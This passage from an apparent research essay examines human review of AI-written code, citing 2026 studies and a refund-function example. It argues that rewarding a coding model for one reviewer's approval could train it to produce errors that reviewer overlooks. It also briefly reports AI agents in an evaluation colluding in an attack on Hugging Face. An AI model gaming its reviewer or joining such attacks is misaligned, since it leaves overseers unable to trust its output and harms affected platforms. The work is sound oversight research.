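| Reader | Question | What helps them |
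|---|---|---|
| Today's reviewer | Should this change go in? | A short change that looks like the code around it |
| Later maintainer | What can I change without breaking something? | The reasons behind decisions |
| Security auditor | How could someone misuse this? | Visible limits on what the code accepts |
| Incident investigator | What went wrong, and how did the fault get in? | Records of what ran, what wrote it and on whose instructions |
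| Regulator's expert | Does this follow the rules? | A clear link from each rule to the code that applies it |

### One change, five readers

Suppose an insurance company's coding agent adds a function that works out the refund when a customer cancels a one-year policy:

```python
def refund(premium, days_left):
    return premium * days_left / 365
```

The reviewer has worked on the project for years. They know that all its calculations treat a year as 365 days and that the cancellation form rejects impossible values of `days_left`. The function is very clear to this reader, and they approve it in seconds.

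A maintainer who finds the function two years later can't tell whether someone chose 365 deliberately or forgot about leap years. An auditor wants to know what stops a caller from passing 1,000 days and getting a refund larger than what the customer paid. An investigator looking into wrong refunds needs to know why the agent used this formula. The regulator's expert has to compare the formula with policy terms that aren't in the code.

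The line may also be wrong. If the terms promise a refund based on the actual length of the policy, a customer who paid $1,000 for a 366-day year and cancels halfway through should get $500, but the function returns $501.37. The code looks the same whether or not it matches the terms. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment with planted bugs of this kind, including a fixed 365-day year in an insurance calculation. AI reviewers caught between 0 and 100 percent of the bugs, depending on the model and on how easy it was to guess the convention from the code. The experiment didn't test people, but a person who doesn't know the terms would also have to guess.

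Two comments would help most of the other readers without changing what the function does:

```python
def refund(premium, days_left):
    # Policy terms, section 4: refund 1/365 of the premium per unused day.
    # The cancellation form only accepts values of days_left from 0 to 365.
    return premium * days_left / 365
```

Reading the comments takes the reviewer a few seconds at most, so the readers' needs don't really conflict here. But rewarding the model for the reviewer's approval gives it no reason to add the comments, and would discourage it from adding them if the reviewer finds them too obvious to include.

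The investigator needs records from outside the code as well as comments. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. Even perfectly readable code would have explained little about how the agents came to cooperate.

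### How much AI-written code do people review?

A reward for pleasing the reviewer also assumes that someone reviews the code. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared pull requests from agents and from people in the same public repositories, using agent data from the first seven months of 2025. Developers or bots merged 9.6 percent of the agents' pull requests and 2.9 percent of the human ones within two minutes and with no recorded review or comment.

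Someone may have read the code even when there is no record of it. Owners or members of the repository launched 44 percent of the agents' pull requests, and some of them probably looked at the code before opening the request. But a later investigator would find no trace of what they checked.

What happened to an agent's pull request also depended heavily on the repository. Across 280 repositories, Russo estimated how much the typical time to merge or close a pull request varied between repositories, after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change. This variance was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people. If people's pull requests typically take several hours, they take about 2.2 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average. For agents' pull requests, the factor is about 2.8. Rejections also varied more between repositories for agents than for people,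 but the number of review rounds and comments did not clearly do so. Part of the gap may arise before review, since the size of agents' changes also varied more between repositories.

An average across all repositories is therefore a poor guide to how closely people oversee agents in any one repository. Russo also found that only 7 of 316 repositories had a stated policy on AI contributions in force, although more than half had an instruction file for agents.

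Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61 percent of 33,596 agent pull requests received no review. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, however, their counts imply that at least one person took part in reviewing 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the humans'. But among reviewed pull requests, people alone reviewed 8 percent of the agents' and 25 percent of the humans', while AI tools reviewed the rest, either alone or with people. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 2 percent on human pull requests.

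In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code written by AI agents, and 51 percent found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

Reviewers also need to know about code that the change doesn't touch. In one case, a reviewer's whole comment on an agent's change was to use `rootedParentOf`, an existing function defined elsewhere. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for references like this and found them in 6.5 percent. The true share is probably higher, because a check of a sample suggested the search missed about 40 percent of such references.

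The odds that a comment contained one rose by about 35 percent for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Most of the rise was between small and mid-sized repositories, and it was similar for human pull requests, so Farrag's results don't show that agents have a special problem with large projects. But they do show a limit on how much readable code helps an overseer. An auditor who reads only the change would have no reason to object to a new function that is perfectly clear but duplicates an old one.

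### Does familiar code get less scrutiny?

Repository conventions make new code look familiar, and reviewers may approve familiar-looking code faster without understanding it any better. This is an inference, with some indirect evidence. Jbara and Feitelson saw readers skim the later repetitions of a pattern. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking experiment in which people spent less time looking at code that avoided deep nesting, while logic errors did not affect their overall time. It also cites a study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more of the bugs. If both results hold generally, reviewers could spend less time looking at tidy code even when it is wrong.

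Tidy code may need less review time, because reviewers who don't have to work out an unfamiliar layout or error-handling style can concentrate on the logic. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) offer a little support for this in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. They watched 14 developers in Bangladesh build an application with AI tools, then asked them to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written the critical code by hand went straight to the right file, while three others couldn't find it at all. Two developers who had typed almost none of their code were as fast as those who had written everything themselves. Their teams' shared instructions had made the agent use structures they already knew.

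The observations of those two developers are encouraging for later maintainers, who need to find their way around the code. But Latif and colleagues didn't plant bugs and count how many each developer noticed, so their study can't show whether familiarity helps reviewers catch mistakes.

They also surveyed 116 developers, and almost all had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who more often accepted code because it "looks right" reported such bugs more often (Spearman correlation 0.66), and those who read more carefully reported them less often (−0.53). These are self-reports, and developers who have missed a bug may simply remember more of both the bugs and the times they accepted code because it looked right. Code can look right because it follows a convention, it is tidy or the agent described it well. One respondent had merged a faulty change after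 a skim and wrote that the agent's "confident tone did the reviewing for me".

Simple code can also be unsafe. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples and found that AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive than human code but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The models it tested are now old, so the difference may have changed, but treating simplicity as a sign of safety could still mislead a reviewer.

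### How well do people catch AI mistakes?

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports the experiment closest to real oversight. The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, saw a short, working Python function with an AI-written assertion and had to decide whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true, in this case about the function's result.

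Participants recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. They spent an average of 97 seconds on the incorrect assertions they accepted and 123 seconds on the ones they caught. Neither general programming experience nor Python experience predicted who would do better.

Some assertions came with an AI-written comment describing them, but even exact comments didn't make people significantly more accurate than no comment. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions made people less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than no comment did. These results are a reason for caution about any plan to serve several readers by adding explanations, including the comments in the refund function. A comment can describe the rule the code is meant to follow, but someone still has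 to check that the code follows it.

Style may matter for reasons other than familiarity. Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, and they did better on assertions they could compare with the function's description one condition at a time. If this holds for ordinary code, overseers would benefit most from code that follows the order and terms of its specification. The repository's usual style may not do that.

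Other recent experiments used suitable code but measured something else. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in Python files and told 32 practitioners that an AI had written some sections, although people had written all of them. The participants looked at the labelled sections for up to 60 percent longer, but how thoroughly they read, measured by the distance their eyes jumped between pauses, hardly changed. The researchers didn't score how many faults the participants found.

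Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. The engineers rated the same code as slightly less readable when its author was described as a junior developer rather than a very senior one. Saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. Readability ratings can therefore depend on who reviewers think wrote the code, which is a good reason to measure oversight in some other way.

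None of these experiments compared how many defects people found in code written in familiar and unfamiliar styles. We still don't know whether matching a repository's conventions makes its reviewers more or less likely to catch mistakes.

### Could a model learn what its reviewer overlooks?

Rewarding a model for one reviewer's approval may train it to make errors that reviewer tends to miss, even if nobody intends this and the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a model writes 100 faulty changes. Fifty have obvious errors, of which the reviewer catches 90 percent, and fifty have subtle errors, of which the reviewer catches 10 percent. The reviewer then approves 5 changes with obvious errors and 45 with subtle ones, so 90 percent of the rewarded changes have subtle errors. Training on these rewards would discourage obvious errors far more than subtle ones.

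This is also an inference, since none of these studies trained a model on one reviewer's approval and then counted the remaining defects. But Kaufman and Murali's results show what a reward based on such approval would look like. The table treats each judgement that an assertion was correct as an approval.

| Assertions judged | Approved when correct | Approved when incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 51% |
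| Those about finding the items two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| Those about whether any two numbers are closer than a given distance | 77% | 82% |

On average, approval is 23 percentage points higher for correct assertions than for incorrect ones, so it is a useful signal. But it would barely distinguish right from wrong for the function that finds shared items, and it would slightly favour the incorrect assertion for the one that looks for close numbers. These are two of the functions on which people were worst at spotting the error. Only about a dozen people judged each assertion, so the five-point difference could easily be chance. Still, a model that writes thousands of programs will meet many cases like these.

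Approval also depends on more than the code's quality. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects with more past acceptances. This may partly reflect better suggestions or easier work, but a reward based on a lenient reviewer's approval would be high even for mediocre code.

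In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between two AI-written fixes for each of four security flaws. They favoured fixes with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw. When the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the two, some switched to it. Four of the participants were accredited security evaluators, the closest match in these studies to the auditor in the table above. However, the researchers had checked beforehand that all the fixes worked, so the experiment didn't test whether participants would notice a faulty one.

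Real merges don't guarantee security. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security-related pull requests by agents. A scanner found at least one new weakness in 15 percent of them. Maintainers merged just over half of the 675, including many flawed ones. Some scanner warnings are false alarms, but a reward based only on merging would count merged changes with real flaws as successes.

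The obvious remedy is to use several reviewers with different blind spots and add automatic checks. A subtle error that one reviewer catches 10 percent of the time might be easy for another to catch. An AI could be one of the reviewers, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and didn't save time. Developers could also withhold part of the reward until other people have tried to predict what the code does, so that a change has to make sense to someone besides the person who approved it.

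### When the conventions come from earlier AI output

A repository reward is partly a way of learning from people, because the existing code reflects its maintainers' choices. That becomes less true as AI writes more of the repository. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied real sessions with coding agents and found that in 41 percent of them, the agents wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code. Code from such sessions also had scanner-detected vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone.

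Suppose that in one repository, 90 percent of the functions people wrote raise an exception when something goes wrong, but only 30 percent of an agent's functions do.

| Share of functions written by AI | Share of all functions that raise exceptions |
|---|---|
| 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 42% |

Once AI has written more than two-thirds of the functions, most functions in the repository no longer raise exceptions. A reward for matching the majority would then favour the agent's habit, even though no maintainer decided to change the convention. If the agent imitates the majority more strongly as that majority grows, the change will speed up after that point. The numbers are invented and the argument is an inference, because none of the studies here followed a repository's conventions through such a change.

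Better evidence supports the first step, that assistants copy flaws from the code they are shown. *Comment Traps* (2025) tested AI assistants on files containing faulty code that had been commented out, so it never runs. The assistants still used it as a reference, and the number of defects in their new code rose by up to 58 percent. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) investigates the same danger with code that does run, and asks agents whether they made their choices to be consistent.

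However, a convention can be useful even if an AI agent introduced it. If an agent handles errors the same way throughout a repository, a maintainer can learn the pattern once and use it everywhere, and an auditor can search for code that departs from it. A stable house style helps nearly all later readers. The danger is greatest when the style drifts unnoticed, because readers then rely on expectations that are no longer true.

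A team can keep the benefits of consistency by choosing the standard itself. It could score new code against written rules that maintainers have approved, or against a fixed sample of code they have reviewed closely, instead of whatever is currently in the repository. The two fast developers in the study by Latif and colleagues worked this way, since their teams had written the instructions. Maintainers can change a convention by changing the sample, which leaves a record of the decision for the investigator.

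### A test that could settle the question

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' thinking, including fatigue and over-reliance on automation. If such a study varied both the code's style and its readers, it could also show which reader a reward should be designed for.

The researchers could start with two repositories that follow opposite conventions, like the two that contained `get_port`. They would write each change in both styles, adjusting the callers so that both versions behave identically, and plant a defect in half of the changes. Some defects would be ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong comparison. Others would break a rule that isn't visible in the changed code, like the 365-day year. Khojah and colleagues rotated their labels so that some people saw a piece of code with a label and others saw it without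 one. The researchers could rotate the styles the same way, so that nobody sees both versions of a change.

The readers would include people who have worked in the repository, experienced programmers who are new to it, and security auditors. Each would decide whether to approve a change, point out any defects, and predict what the code does for several inputs, including an unusual one. The researchers could also collect readability ratings, but only to test whether the ratings predict the other results.

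Researchers should subtract the share of sound changes that people wrongly reject from the share of defects they find, because a reviewer who rejects everything would find every defect. By this measure, Kaufman and Murali's participants scored 49 − 26 = 23 points, where guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 100.

| Result when code follows the house style | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
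| Reviewers are faster and judge at least as well | Familiarity frees attention, so rewarding conventions helps oversight |
| Reviewers are faster but miss more defects | Familiarity lowers scrutiny, so such a reward needs independent checks |
| Insiders judge better but auditors judge worse | The reward should not depend on the insiders' approval alone |

The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between finding 50 and 60 percent of defects, the researchers would need about 390 judgements of faulty code in each style. If each person judged four faulty changes per style, that would take nearly 100 people in each group of readers, assuming the judgements are independent. Detecting a ten-point difference between two groups in the effect of style would take about twice as many people per group. Because auditors are scarce, the researchers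 might have to design that comparison to detect only a larger difference.

A second experiment could test for blind spots. Researchers would train one copy of a model on a single reviewer's approval and another on the approval and predictions of a changing group of readers. They would then give both copies the same new tasks and use thorough hidden tests to count the defects in the changes that the single reviewer approves. If the first copy's approved changes contain more defects, it has learned from its reward to satisfy the reviewer at the expense of everyone who depends on the review.
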